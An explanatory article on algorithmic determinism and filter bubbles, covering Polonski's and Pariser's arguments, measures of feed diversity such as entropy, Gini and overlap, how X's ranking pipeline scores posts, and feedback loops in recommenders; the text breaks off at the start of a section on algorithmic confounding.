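# Algorithmic determinism in online information flows: how recommendation systems and automated accounts can narrow what people see

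## What algorithmic determinism claims and how it can be measured

Algorithmic determinism is the claim that automated selection based on past data makes what people see, and then what they do, increasingly fixed and predictable. The claim is mostly about recommender systems, software that chooses and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond. They pick the next video on YouTube, the next song on Spotify and the order of posts on Facebook, Instagram and X. Since about 2010, critics have argued that these systems narrow people's view of the world. Others have answered that the narrowing is small, or that people cause most of it themselves.

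A platform holds far more material than anyone could look at, so the platform has to choose what to show first. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. An algorithmic feed selects and orders posts by the user's predicted response, and often adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. The predictions are based on engagement, meaning recorded responses such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. People can respond only to what the platform has shown them, and the platform then trains its software on those responses. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes people's behaviour and that behaviour becomes its next training data.

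Some of the recorded behaviour comes from bots, which are accounts run wholly or mainly by software. Their likes and clicks enter the same logs as everyone else's. Bots can therefore influence people who never see their posts directly, either because other users pass the material along or because the recommender learns from the bots' activity.

Exposure is what a platform shows a person. It is less than what is available and usually more than what the person clicks, and it does not determine what the person believes. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information that automated personalisation produces for one person. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly meet views they already share, whatever the cause, so a mailing list or a village pub can be one without any algorithm. Affective polarisation, which often comes up in the same discussions, is the gap between how warmly people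 feel toward their own political side and how warmly they feel toward the other. A feed can narrow without changing these feelings.

### Polonski's argument

Vyacheslav Polonski, then a doctoral candidate at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued for the claim under this name in *Algorithmic determinism and the limits of artificial intelligence* (Polonski, 2016), shortly before the 2016 US presidential election. The essay begins with an imagined day in 2020, when a personal assistant picks the user's breakfast, workout songs and news, recommends voting Democrat based on the user's earlier opinions, and offers to cast the ballot.

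The argument starts from the fact that machine learning models find patterns in records of the past. Polonski's example is a neural network trained on pictures of past US presidents, which predicted that Donald Trump would win. All the presidents in the pictures were men, so the network could not learn that gender was irrelevant. Polonski thinks the fault in most such cases lies in the data rather than in the programmers' prejudices.

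The software then uses these records to build a profile of the user's habits, tastes, personality traits and social connections, which Polonski calls an algorithmic identity. The profile is based on what the platform can measure, not on the user's own sense of self. Each user also has only one profile, although people behave differently at work, in a bar and in church, and sometimes want to try out being someone else.

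A system that has only this simplified profile of a person will recommend more of what they liked before, whether books, films or acquaintances. This makes change harder, because a person who mostly sees options like their past choices has fewer occasions to choose differently, and the system records each repeated choice as confirmation of the profile. Polonski calls the end state "an algorithmic Groundhog Day".

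The argument is weakest in moving from its first step to its third. Recommenders do extrapolate from behaviour, and *The Behavioral Code*, a book chapter on recommenders and behaviourism, identifies this as the one assumption that the various techniques share. But the behaviour need not be the user's own. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) uses a formulation from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan to describe the question that most social media recommenders try to answer, which is how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. Recommendations based on other people's behaviour can be entirely new to the user. Whether a given system repeats or broadens what a user sees therefore has to be measured, and Polonski's essay contains no measurements of anyone's feed. Its presidential example illustrates a blind spot in training data but does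 not demonstrate a loop, since that network recommended nothing to anybody and learned nothing from the reaction.

Polonski makes both a cautious and a strong version of the claim, and the cautious one is worth testing. In it, algorithms that use past actions "tend" to reproduce established patterns, and beliefs "run the risk" of getting stuck in a cycle. Elsewhere, Polonski writes that the past "unequivocally dictates" the future.

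### Pariser's filter bubble

Eli Pariser, an American activist and former director of the campaign group MoveOn.org, had already said much of this. *Eli Pariser on the future of the Internet* (Parramore, 2010), published in Salon, described an "invisible feedback loop" that Pariser called the filter bubble. In *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser (2011) argued that people's past interests would determine what they saw in future and leave less room for unexpected encounters.

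The book dates the change to 4 December 2009, when Google announced personalised search for everyone and began using 57 signals, such as location, browser and earlier searches, to guess which results a user would want. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". Both were educated, left-leaning women from the American Northeast. One got news of the spill on her first page of results, while the other got investment information and nothing about the spill except an advertisement from BP. Pariser had also noticed that conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed, which he attributed to clicking on progressive friends' links more often.

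Pariser describes the software behind filter bubbles as "prediction engines" that keep refining a theory of who each user is and what the user will want next. He sees three differences from older partisan media. Each person is alone in a filter bubble, whereas even a niche cable channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because the site does not disclose its guesses about the user. And nobody chooses to enter it, as they would choose to switch on Fox News. The book also reaches Polonski's conclusion in nearly the same words, warning of "a kind of informational determinism" in which past clicks determine what comes next, and of an "endless you-loop". The worry about simplified identity also predates 2016. Pariser quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who objected in the 1990s that a software agent's model of its user would be "a cartoon model".

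Polonski worries most about the individual's development, while Pariser worries most about citizens no longer sharing a stock of facts. In an interview with The Marginalian on the day *The Filter Bubble* (2011) came out, Pariser complained that clicks favour sex, gossip and personal relevance over what people need to know, such as news of a war. He also thought that prediction leads to safe choices. Netflix, he said, is more likely to show a film that the customer will rate at four stars than one with an even chance of five stars or one. The second film has an expected rating of three, so a system that ranks by expected rating will always place it below the first, even though the customer might like it more. Pariser later replied to a study of Facebook in a piece carried by Gizmodo, where he separated two concerns that the book had combined. One is that algorithms surround people with media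 that support their existing beliefs, and the other is that they push down news of public importance.

The BP searches are weak evidence because they involve two people and one query, and nothing shows that personalisation caused the difference. Roth (2019), in *Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes*, cites an experiment in which Dillahunt and colleagues sent identical queries to Google and Bing from different browsers, all in private mode to minimise personalisation. The results still differed, so two friends comparing their results cannot distinguish this kind of variation from a filter bubble.

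### Three claims that can come apart

"Algorithms narrow what people see" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be evidence against another.

- **Less variety for one person.** The range of topics, sources or views in an individual's feed shrinks.
- **More sameness between people.** Different people's exposure, consumption or writing becomes more alike. The usual word is homogenisation.
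- **Lock-in.** Early events bring about a state that later choices rarely reverse, so that past behaviour fixes future exposure.

Pariser claims that the bubble reduces the variety each person sees. He also calls it a "centrifugal force", which implies that people grow less alike as each ends up in a separate universe. Under homogenisation, by contrast, people grow more alike because everyone drifts toward the same hits. A critic who blames recommenders for both reduced individual variety and homogenisation has to explain how they occur together. Recommenders could show everyone the same few things, for example, but one effect does not follow from the other. Simulation studies have often found that individuals consume a wider range while the population as a whole consumes a narrower one, a result that Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) discuss as the diversity paradox in *The Diversity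 Paradox Revisited*.

Lock-in is independent of both. A community can get stuck with a broad mix of content, or settle on a narrow mix that lasts only a month. Lock-in also does not require personalisation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), a paper about language models that learn from their users and then teach them, treats the echo chambers of recommenders as the closest analogy. It argues that tailoring a model to each user would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, and that lock-in can occur with any number of people.

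The word "determinism" is also confusing here because computer scientists use it differently. A deterministic algorithm always gives the same output for the same input. "Put the post with the most clicks on top" is such a rule, but its input is the behaviour of a crowd that reacts to the ranking. Suppose two equally good posts go up at nine in the morning. The first visitor clicks on one of them, it moves to the top, more people see it there, and by noon it has a lead the other will never close. If the first visitor had clicked on the other post, that one would have won under the same rule. Anyone could have predicted that one post would get most of the attention, but not which one. Experiments with online music markets have produced hits in much the same way.

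The same holds for individuals. Jonathan McPhie, who was in charge of personalised search at Google, told Pariser it was nearly impossible to guess how the algorithms would shape any particular user's experience because there were too many variables. A platform may still be good at predicting what someone will click tonight. Polonski's thesis requires that a person's past exposure and behaviour increasingly determine what they see later. This can be true even if the system's long-run results surprise its engineers.

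### The charge of technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change by itself, and that people and institutions merely follow. Potter (2023), in *Contingent Encounters*, criticises the filter-bubble thesis as technologically determinist. Potter argues that the thesis overrates the power of algorithms, leaves out what users do with them, and distracts from the wider social causes of polarisation, above all economic inequality and divisive political speech. Potter draws on the French philosopher Louis Althusser, who held that any social arrangement, however stable it looks, could have turned out differently. A user may belong to a tight cluster of fans of one sports team but have loose, mixed connections on every other subject. Potter also cites the media scholar Axel Bruns, who argues that chance encounters with opposing views are more common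 on social media than offline.

The charge is fair against sentences like the one about a past that "unequivocally dictates" the future, but much weaker against the claim of a tendency. A shop that puts sweets beside the till sells more sweets, although no customer has to buy any, and the customers who don't buy them do not disprove the effect. In the same way, a ranking system can shift the odds for millions of people while each of them stays free to search, unfollow or log off. Potter concedes something close to this, arguing that platforms depend on advertising and so favour inflammatory material that keeps people watching, which subtly limits people's choices even as their sources become more varied. This is also a systematic pull, and Potter disagrees with Pariser more about where it leads than about whether it exists. For Potter, it leads toward whatever provokes people, whether or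 not they find it agreeable.

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) turns the tendency view into an ethical argument. In its example, Alice scrolls past photographs of friends at parties and grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets, because the software has learned that users like her tend to click at that point, and buys two. Nobody at the company needs to have intended this, and Alice could have kept scrolling. Graff argues that such influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the company could have refrained. The argument is modeled on negligence, where creating an avoidable risk is enough.

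User agency remains a serious rival explanation, since studies of real users attribute much of the narrowing to people's own choices. But the effects of choices and algorithms are hard to separate when the algorithms learn from those choices, and a click may not express a choice at all. Brown explains this last point using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want. Someone who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it. They may also have found it eye-catching but consider such videos a waste of time, watched it out of hatred, or stopped because their spouse started talking to them. The log records twelve seconds in every case, and the system will recommend more videos of the kind. Brown also cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that were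 hard to override. Without being paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks, and a system that learns from such people's behaviour will miss what they would endorse.

So far this supports Polonski, but Brown's other argument does not. Being oneself also takes self-knowledge, much of which comes from friends, parents and, Brown suggests, recommenders. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept offering her series with lesbian storylines and bisexual characters, and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". The software's profile of House, built from other people's behaviour, reflected her sexuality before she recognised it and helped change how she saw herself. Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a stream of conservative religious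 content because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah wrongly concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her family. Brown proposes recommenders that users can steer and that explain their suggestions. House's case matters for the deterministic thesis because it shows that prediction from past data can lead to change rather than repetition, though one journalist's experience does not show how often that happens.

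### Measuring variety, sameness and lock-in

Researchers mostly measure variety within one feed by Shannon entropy or something like it. Sort the items into topics and let *p*ᵢ be the share of the feed that goes to topic *i*. The entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when everything is on one topic, and for a given number of topics it is highest when the shares are equal. Take an invented feed split evenly over four topics. Each topic contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which makes 2 bits. If one topic grows to 70 per cent and the others shrink to 10 per cent each, the large topic contributes about 0.36 and the small ones about 0.33 apiece, roughly 1.36 bits in all. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns the figure back into topics: the even feed has the variety of four equal topics, the lopsided one that of about 2.6.

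Entropy depends on how the topics are defined. A feed evenly split among four factions of one political party scores 2 bits, the same as one evenly split among politics, sport, music and science. Entropy is also the same whichever topic has the 70 per cent share, so it cannot test Pariser's complaint that gossip displaces public affairs.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference between all pairs of shares, divided by twice the average share. Zero means perfect equality, and values near 1 mean that one item among many receives nearly everything. The 70/10/10/10 feed has a Gini of 0.45. Researchers more often apply the coefficient to a whole catalogue, to measure how unequally attention is spread across songs or products. They cannot tell from a rise in that figure whether any single listener's range has shrunk.

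The simplest measure of sameness between people is overlap, which is the number of items two users have both seen divided by the number at least one of them has seen. Suppose one user saw items A and B and another saw C and D, so their overlap is 0. A new recommender then shows both of them A, B and C. Their overlap rises to 1. Each user now sees three items instead of two, and if they see each item equally often, each one's entropy rises from 1 bit to about 1.58. Nobody sees D any more, and the Gini coefficient across the four items rises from 0 to 0.25. The recommender has given each user more variety while making what the two users see identical, and measuring only individual variety or only overlap would miss one of these effects.

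Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, express this distinction in a formula. They give every item a position on a numerical scale of genre. They measure diversity between users as the variance of users' average positions, and diversity within users as the average variance of each user's own items. The filter bubble effect is the first quantity divided by the second. If A, B, C and D are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the scale, the two users' averages at the start are 1.5 and 3.5, so the variance between them is 1, the variance within each is 0.25, and the effect is 4. Afterwards both averages are 2 and the effect is 0.

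By this definition, a filter bubble can disappear without anyone seeing more variety, as long as everyone comes to see the same things. Anwar and colleagues found something close to this in their simulations. Recommenders that learned from past consumption weakened the filter bubble effect mainly by making users more alike, while the variety each user consumed stayed about the same. The headline "recommenders reduce filter bubbles" would be accurate, but most readers would wrongly take it to mean that each person sees more variety.

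A snapshot of a feed can't measure lock-in, because a varied feed can still be predictable. A feed might show only politics on Monday, sport on Tuesday, music on Wednesday and science on Thursday, then start again. Over time its topics have the full 2 bits of entropy, yet anyone who knows today's topic knows tomorrow's. The measure needed is the entropy that remains once the past is known, which here is zero. But low remaining entropy doesn't prove lock-in, because a chess enthusiast whose feed has been full of chess for ten years may simply like chess. A proper test has to alter the past. Researchers can give two similar accounts different first weeks, make them behave identically from then on, and see whether their feeds converge. If the feeds stay different, the difference between the first weeks is the cause.

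### The choice of baseline

These measures can show that a feed is narrow only by comparison with something else. If the reader whose feed scores 1.36 bits follows mostly football accounts, a chronological feed might score 0.8, which would mean the recommender has broadened the mix. The same feed is narrow compared with a newspaper with four equal sections, which scores 2 bits. But the newspaper gives every subscriber the same pages, so it does badly on sameness between people, and nobody reads its sections in the proportions it prints them.

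Testing the deterministic thesis requires comparing what people choose with an algorithm to what they would have chosen unaided. Roth uses this comparison to distinguish algorithms that "read our mind" from those that "change our mind". Someone who types "Barack" and accepts the suggestion "Obama" has done what they were going to do anyway, only faster. An algorithm changes minds to the extent that people end up somewhere different from where they would have without it. Roth's baseline is behaviour with no algorithmic processing, or with purely random selection. Such a baseline is hard to find on the web, so for search engines Roth settles for plain matching of the typed words, which is itself a minimal algorithm.

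Barlacchi and colleagues had to construct their baseline. Their simulated shoppers and music listeners take a fixed share of their choices from a recommender and make the rest alone, from a list that consists of 40 per cent generally popular items, 40 per cent personal favourites and 20 per cent random items new to them. The probability of picking item *i* from the list is

*P*(*i*) = e^(*V*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(*V*ⱼ/τ)

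where *V*ᵢ is the item's estimated appeal and τ sets how loosely choice follows appeal. With τ near zero the person always takes the most appealing item; with a very large τ every item on the list is equally likely. This is more lifelike than random choice, but the unaided choices are not wholly unaided. The model updates its list of popular items as it runs, and some of them are popular because other simulated users accepted recommendations for them. Real people have the same problem, since friends, shops and radio stations pass on what recommenders have promoted.

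Users also cannot judge their own case. In The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), ten years after his book, Pariser said that people have always lived in their own information worlds but used to have some idea how far they were from the average. The Markup had just released a tool that used data from more than 2,500 panellists to compare the Facebook feeds of Trump voters and Biden voters side by side. The tool let outsiders see the other side's feed, but it selected the items that differed most, and Pariser noted that content everyone likes, such as cute animals, might not appear. Such a comparison can show that the two groups' feeds differ, but not whether either group sees less than it otherwise would.

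Even with the same measure, recommenders can appear to increase or decrease variety depending on what is compared. Barlacchi and colleagues compared the final states of their simulations and found that individuals often consumed a wider variety of items in runs where they relied more on the recommender. But when the researchers held reliance constant and followed users over time, individual variety fell with every recommender they tried, in both the shopping and the music data. Heavier reliance mainly meant that the decline started from a higher level.

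## How a ranking system builds a feed from past behaviour

To build an algorithmic feed, software gathers posts it might show, predicts how the viewer would respond to each, turns the predictions into a score, and then removes or reorders some of the results. X is the only major social network that has published code for these steps, so they are easiest to follow there. In an invented example, Maya, who repairs bicycles, posts a photograph of an old racing frame on X. An hour later, Tom, who does not follow her, opens his For You feed.

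### Gathering candidates

Running a large model on every recent post each time someone opens the app would be too slow, so the software first assembles a pool of candidate posts. X (2026) describes two main sources for this pool in its documentation for code released in May. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the viewer follows. Phoenix Retrieval searches posts from everyone else, and only it can bring Maya's photograph to Tom.

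In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that the 2025 version of X's code used a pool of some 1,700 posts and had about 35 separate sources for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's reading of the code that X released in August 2026, puts the pool at a few thousand posts. Scoring reduces these to 50, of which 35 are shown and 15 are kept in reserve in case later checks remove any.

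A post that no source retrieves never gets a score, however much Tom might have liked it, and later steps cannot restore it. Retrieval can therefore reduce a feed's variety more than any other step. Most new material also enters the feed through retrieval, since a feed limited to followed accounts would never include Maya. But unfamiliar accounts don't guarantee unfamiliar subjects. If retrieval finds Tom fifty more strangers who post about racing bicycles, he sees more authors but perhaps fewer topics.

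Facebook starts from a smaller pool. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (2026) describes how Facebook collects posts from the user's friends, Pages and groups, then uses a lightweight model to cut them to about 500 before the main scoring. A separate system supplies suggested posts from elsewhere.

### How other people's behaviour enters the feed

Phoenix Retrieval consists of two neural networks. One turns a user's characteristics and engagement history into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. The software measures how well two vectors match by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with Tom at (0.9, 0.2), Maya's photograph at (0.8, 0.1) and a celebrity interview at (0.1, 0.9). The photograph scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the interview 0.09 + 0.18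 = 0.27, so the photograph goes into the pool. Real vectors are much longer, and their numbers have no labels such as "cycling". Training sets the numbers so that users' vectors are close to those of the kinds of post they have engaged with.

This is a modern form of collaborative filtering, which means predicting one person's response from the behaviour of similar people. An older version is simple enough to do by hand. To predict how user *u* will respond to item *i*, take the responses *r* of other users *v* to the item and average them, giving each a weight *s* for how closely that user's record resembles *u*'s:

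*r̂*(*u*, *i*) = Σᵥ *s*(*u*, *v*) *r*(*v*, *i*) / Σᵥ *s*(*u*, *v*)

Suppose Tom's record has a similarity of 0.8 to Ana's and 0.2 to Ben's. Ana liked Maya's photograph, which counts as 1, and Ben scrolled past it, which counts as 0. The prediction for Tom is 0.8. If Ana had also scrolled past, the prediction would be 0 and Tom would probably never see the photograph, even though his own behaviour was the same. The software doesn't need any information about bicycles because it uses only the pattern of likes.

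X's 2025 code included a component called SimClusters, which Bekavac and Mayer describe as grouping some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities by interest. One of its similarity scores could help a post reach people only after the post had at least nine likes. The newer code also has like thresholds, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a practitioner's reading of the release of early December 2026. Mick reports that a post's first and 32nd likes each open another route to strangers. Meta's list of signals for Facebook includes how much a user's friends have engaged with similar content.

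X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system and relies on the model to learn relevance from engagement histories. This is a nearly pure case of Polonski's premise, except that much of the past behaviour is other people's. If Ana starts engaging with posts about opera, Tom may start to see such posts too, without him or anyone at X deciding that he should.

### From predictions to a score

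The candidates next go to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. X adapted this one from its chatbot Grok. For each post, the model estimates the probability that the viewer will take actions such as liking it, replying, reposting it, opening the author's profile, muting the author or reporting the post. The May documentation lists 15 such actions, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code, including an estimate of how many seconds the viewer will spend on the post.

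The score is a weighted sum:

*S* = Σₖ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the predicted probability of action *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight the platform gives that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities and weights have different roles. The probabilities are forecasts that can be right or wrong, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each response is worth, which data cannot settle.

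An invented example with two posts and two actions shows how much depends on the weights. A like always has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Post 2 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.21 |

With a reply weight of 10, post 1 scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.30 and goes first. With a reply weight of 2, post 2 goes first. The order switches at a reply weight of about 6.7. The platform's staff choose this weight, and it is the only thing that changes here. The viewer's past behaviour, the posts and the forecasts stay the same. Past behaviour therefore does not fix what people see on its own, because the same past produces different feeds under different weights.

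Only the ratio between weights affects the order of posts, since doubling every weight doubles every score. When Twitter first published its code in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, a ratio of 27. In August 2026, as Li and Gao note, X cut the reply weight to 5, lowering the ratio to 10. Post 1 would have ranked first under both sets of weights, but a post with slightly fewer expected replies could have dropped from first to second after the cut.

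Actions that signal dislike have negative weights. In X's August code, a report weighs −234. The formula multiplies this weight by the predicted chance that the viewer will report the post, and the weight has to be large because reports are rare. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula does not count the reports or likes a post has received, so people online were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. With the August weights, post 1 scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.15. A predicted report chance of one in a thousand subtracts 0.234, which is enough to push the post below zero for Tom while it stays near the top for Ana.

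Other platforms optimise for other responses. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes Facebook's target as a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube's as expected watch time. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and misleading thumbnails spread across the site. Narayanan explains that platforms rely on engagement because they can measure clicks and viewing time immediately for every post. A company may care about revenue, or about whether users will still be there next year, but it can't trace either to the choice of one post at one moment.

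Adding up the weighted probabilities is also a choice. Under the weights 1 and 10, a post with a 40 per cent chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.40 and beats both posts in the table. Li and Gao call this fungibility, because enough of one response can always make up for the lack of another. They argue that it favours posts from unreliable sources, which draw more of their engagement from quick reactions. Among posts with equal total engagement in their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0 per cent of engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4 per cent for posts linking to high-credibility ones. In their simulations, changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it, whereas requiring some predicted replies or quotes before a post could spread helped. The argument assumes that replies are thoughtful and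 likes are reflexive, but replies to political posts may not be thoughtful.

### Filtering and the final order

In *Visibility Allocation Systems*, Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues (2025) distinguish filtering, which keeps the items that meet a condition, from sorting, which only puts items in order. X filters both before and after scoring, removing duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts past an age limit. Sorting removes nothing, but for most users a low position has much the same effect as removal because they stop scrolling before they reach it. Narayanan cites Instagram's figure that in 2016 users saw only 30 per cent of the posts in their feeds.

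X's model scores each post on its own, without reference to the other candidates. This keeps the scores consistent and lets the software reuse them, but it also means that a tenth post about racing bicycles scores as well as it would have if there were no others. Any preference for a mixed feed has to come from later steps, and people set the rules for those. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several in the August code:

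- **Repeated authors.** An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third 43.75 per cent. Each repeat halves the distance to a floor of 25 per cent.
- **Unfollowed accounts.** The software multiplies the scores of their posts by 0.75, so Maya's photograph needs a score a third higher than an original post by someone Tom follows. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same discount.
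- **New material.** One post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can move up to around the fifteenth place.
- **Similar posts.** A selection step balances high scores against resemblance between posts, among roughly the top 150.

X handles similar posts with a determinantal point process. In its standard form, this method gives a pair of posts a value proportional to *q*₁²*q*₂²(1 − *s*²), where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the posts' qualities and *s* is their similarity. Two nearly identical posts, with *s* = 0.9, get a factor of 0.19, while two unrelated ones, with *s* = 0.1, get 0.99, so at equal quality the unrelated pair has about five times the value. X can adjust the balance between score and variety with a single setting, which was 0.65 in the August code.

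The penalty on repeated authors prevents one person from filling the feed, but it would still allow 35 people to make the same point. The discount on unfollowed accounts reduces variety by favouring accounts the user already follows. All of these rules apply after retrieval, so they can only rearrange what the earlier steps have gathered.

A separate set of visibility rules can hide a post altogether. Posts from unfollowed accounts go through 26 more checks than posts from followed ones. Some of these checks use spam detectors that X has set to catch as much spam as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags Maya's photograph, it disappears from Tom's feed, but Maya's followers still see it.

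### What the platforms disclose

X has made its disclosures in stages, and each has left something out. Bekavac and Mayer traced every decision in the 2025 code back from the finished feed to its source. They found 13 places where the running code depended on something X had not released. The ranking model was missing, and all 30 ranking weights had a placeholder value of zero. The release did not define the labels that Grok attached to posts, such as "spam" and "low quality". It also still contained unused parts of the 2023 system, which could mislead readers. In 2023, the software multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which X sells, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. These boosts no longer ran by 2025, but the model still received the author's verification status, and nobody outside X could determine its effect.

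One of the Grok labels classified posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But with logging turned on, the software could record how many posts of each kind it had served to each viewer. X could therefore measure the political variety of individual feeds, which outside researchers have to estimate from samples.

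X published the code for a rewritten system in January 2026. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers objected that the code wasn't transparent in a way that would help anyone understand how X works. The August release partly addressed this objection by including real weights and filtering rules. According to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, and X also began letting active users download a record of labels applied to their accounts and posts.

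The published weights soon go out of date. By Mick's reading, the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December, in four steps. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty shrank slightly, from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. These labels are supposed to cancel the points for predicted replies, but the final switch for this rule is not in the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was on. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, and they cannot recompute anyone's feed without the engagement records of real users.

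Meta discloses less. Its page on Facebook Feed lists dozens of signals, such as how many seconds a user has spent on status updates in the past 14 days, and how often the user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the past week. But it omits the weights, which are the most consequential numbers, so readers can't tell which responses Facebook favours. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters in plain language, and the largest must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling.

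### What people engage with and what they say they want

No term in the weighted sum measures whether Tom would choose the post on reflection. An angry reply and a friendly one both count as replies, much as Brown's twelve seconds of viewing could have meant enjoyment or disgust. The negative terms come closest to correcting this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Narayanan welcomed their large weights in the 2023 formula because they let people improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. But most people react to posts far more often than they tell the system what they want or don't want.

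In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological baseline in a preregistered audit. The ranking amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users said that such posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them. For politics at least, this is hard to reconcile with the defence that a feed gives people what they want. The comparison with the chronological baseline also shows that following angry accounts cannot be the whole explanation.

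Ranking by engagement makes political feeds more hostile. Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if the ranking used people's stated preferences instead. Angry, partisan and hostile posts became less common, but users might also have seen more posts that agreed with their existing views, which may narrow their feeds.

A later study of X found something similar. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each person's answers with the posts in their Following and For You feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed. Epstein and Bernstein attribute this to engagement, since people often respond to what offends them. Some of the mismatch could also come from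 how candidate posts are gathered rather than from the ranking weights, because people probably choose whom to follow partly for shared values, while For You also includes posts from strangers. Either way, the finding conflicts with Pariser's picture of a feed that surrounds people with what they already believe. The team has built a browser extension that reorders feeds by the values users state, though Epstein warns that it could end up echoing their personal tastes.

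## How recommenders that learn from their own results concentrate attention

A recommender logs a user's clicks and skips and uses them to choose what to show that user later, which creates a feedback loop. The log has no responses to items the system never showed, so nobody can tell from it whether people would have liked them.

### How one missed click can remove a topic

Suppose Tom likes cycling and gardening equally, and clicks on half of the posts he sees about either. A very simple recommender estimates his interest in a topic by dividing his clicks by the number of posts shown, and always shows the topic with the higher estimate. It starts with one post on each. Tom clicks on the cycling post, but is interrupted before he gets to the gardening one. The estimates are now 100 per cent for cycling and 0 for gardening, so the next post is about cycling. As Tom sees more cycling posts,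 the cycling estimate gradually settles near 50 per cent. It can never reach 0, because the first click stays in the average, so the recommender never shows him gardening again.

Half of the people with exactly Tom's tastes will click on just one of the first two posts and never see the other topic again. The engineers would have trouble noticing the problem because the cycling estimate is accurate and the log contains no gardening posts after the first day, so there are no later gardening predictions to check.

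The usual remedy is exploration, which means showing some items with lower predictions to learn how people respond to them. Suppose the recommender picks the topic at random for one post in ten. Gardening gets half of those, or one post in 20. After 400 posts, Tom has seen about 20 more gardening posts and clicked on ten of them, which brings the estimate to 10 out of 21, or 48 per cent. The cycling estimate fluctuates around 50 per cent, so sooner or later gardening will overtake it and become the favourite.

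Neither topic can now vanish permanently, but at any given moment the current favourite still gets 95 per cent of the posts, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Exploration corrects the estimates of each topic's appeal, but to even out the feed, the engineers would also have to change the rule for choosing posts, for instance by showing topics in proportion to their estimated appeal.

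Exploration can also reduce clicks. If Tom disliked gardening and clicked on only one gardening post in ten, showing him five gardening posts in every hundred would lose the platform two clicks. A company that ranks by engagement therefore has a reason to keep exploration small. One example of limited exploration is X's rule that can lift one little-seen post to around fifteenth place.

The same thing can happen to a song or a product when a whole crowd takes Tom's place. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour already popular items more than their appeal would justify. Web search has a version of this bias. Google's original PageRank method ranks a page partly by how many other pages link to it, and Roth notes that this steers readers and web authors toward pages that already have many links. Some of those authors then link to these pages themselves.

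### Retraining when tastes stay the same

A recommender's log of user activity mixes what people like with what the system showed them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates what happens when a recommender trains on such a log without correcting for the system's influence.

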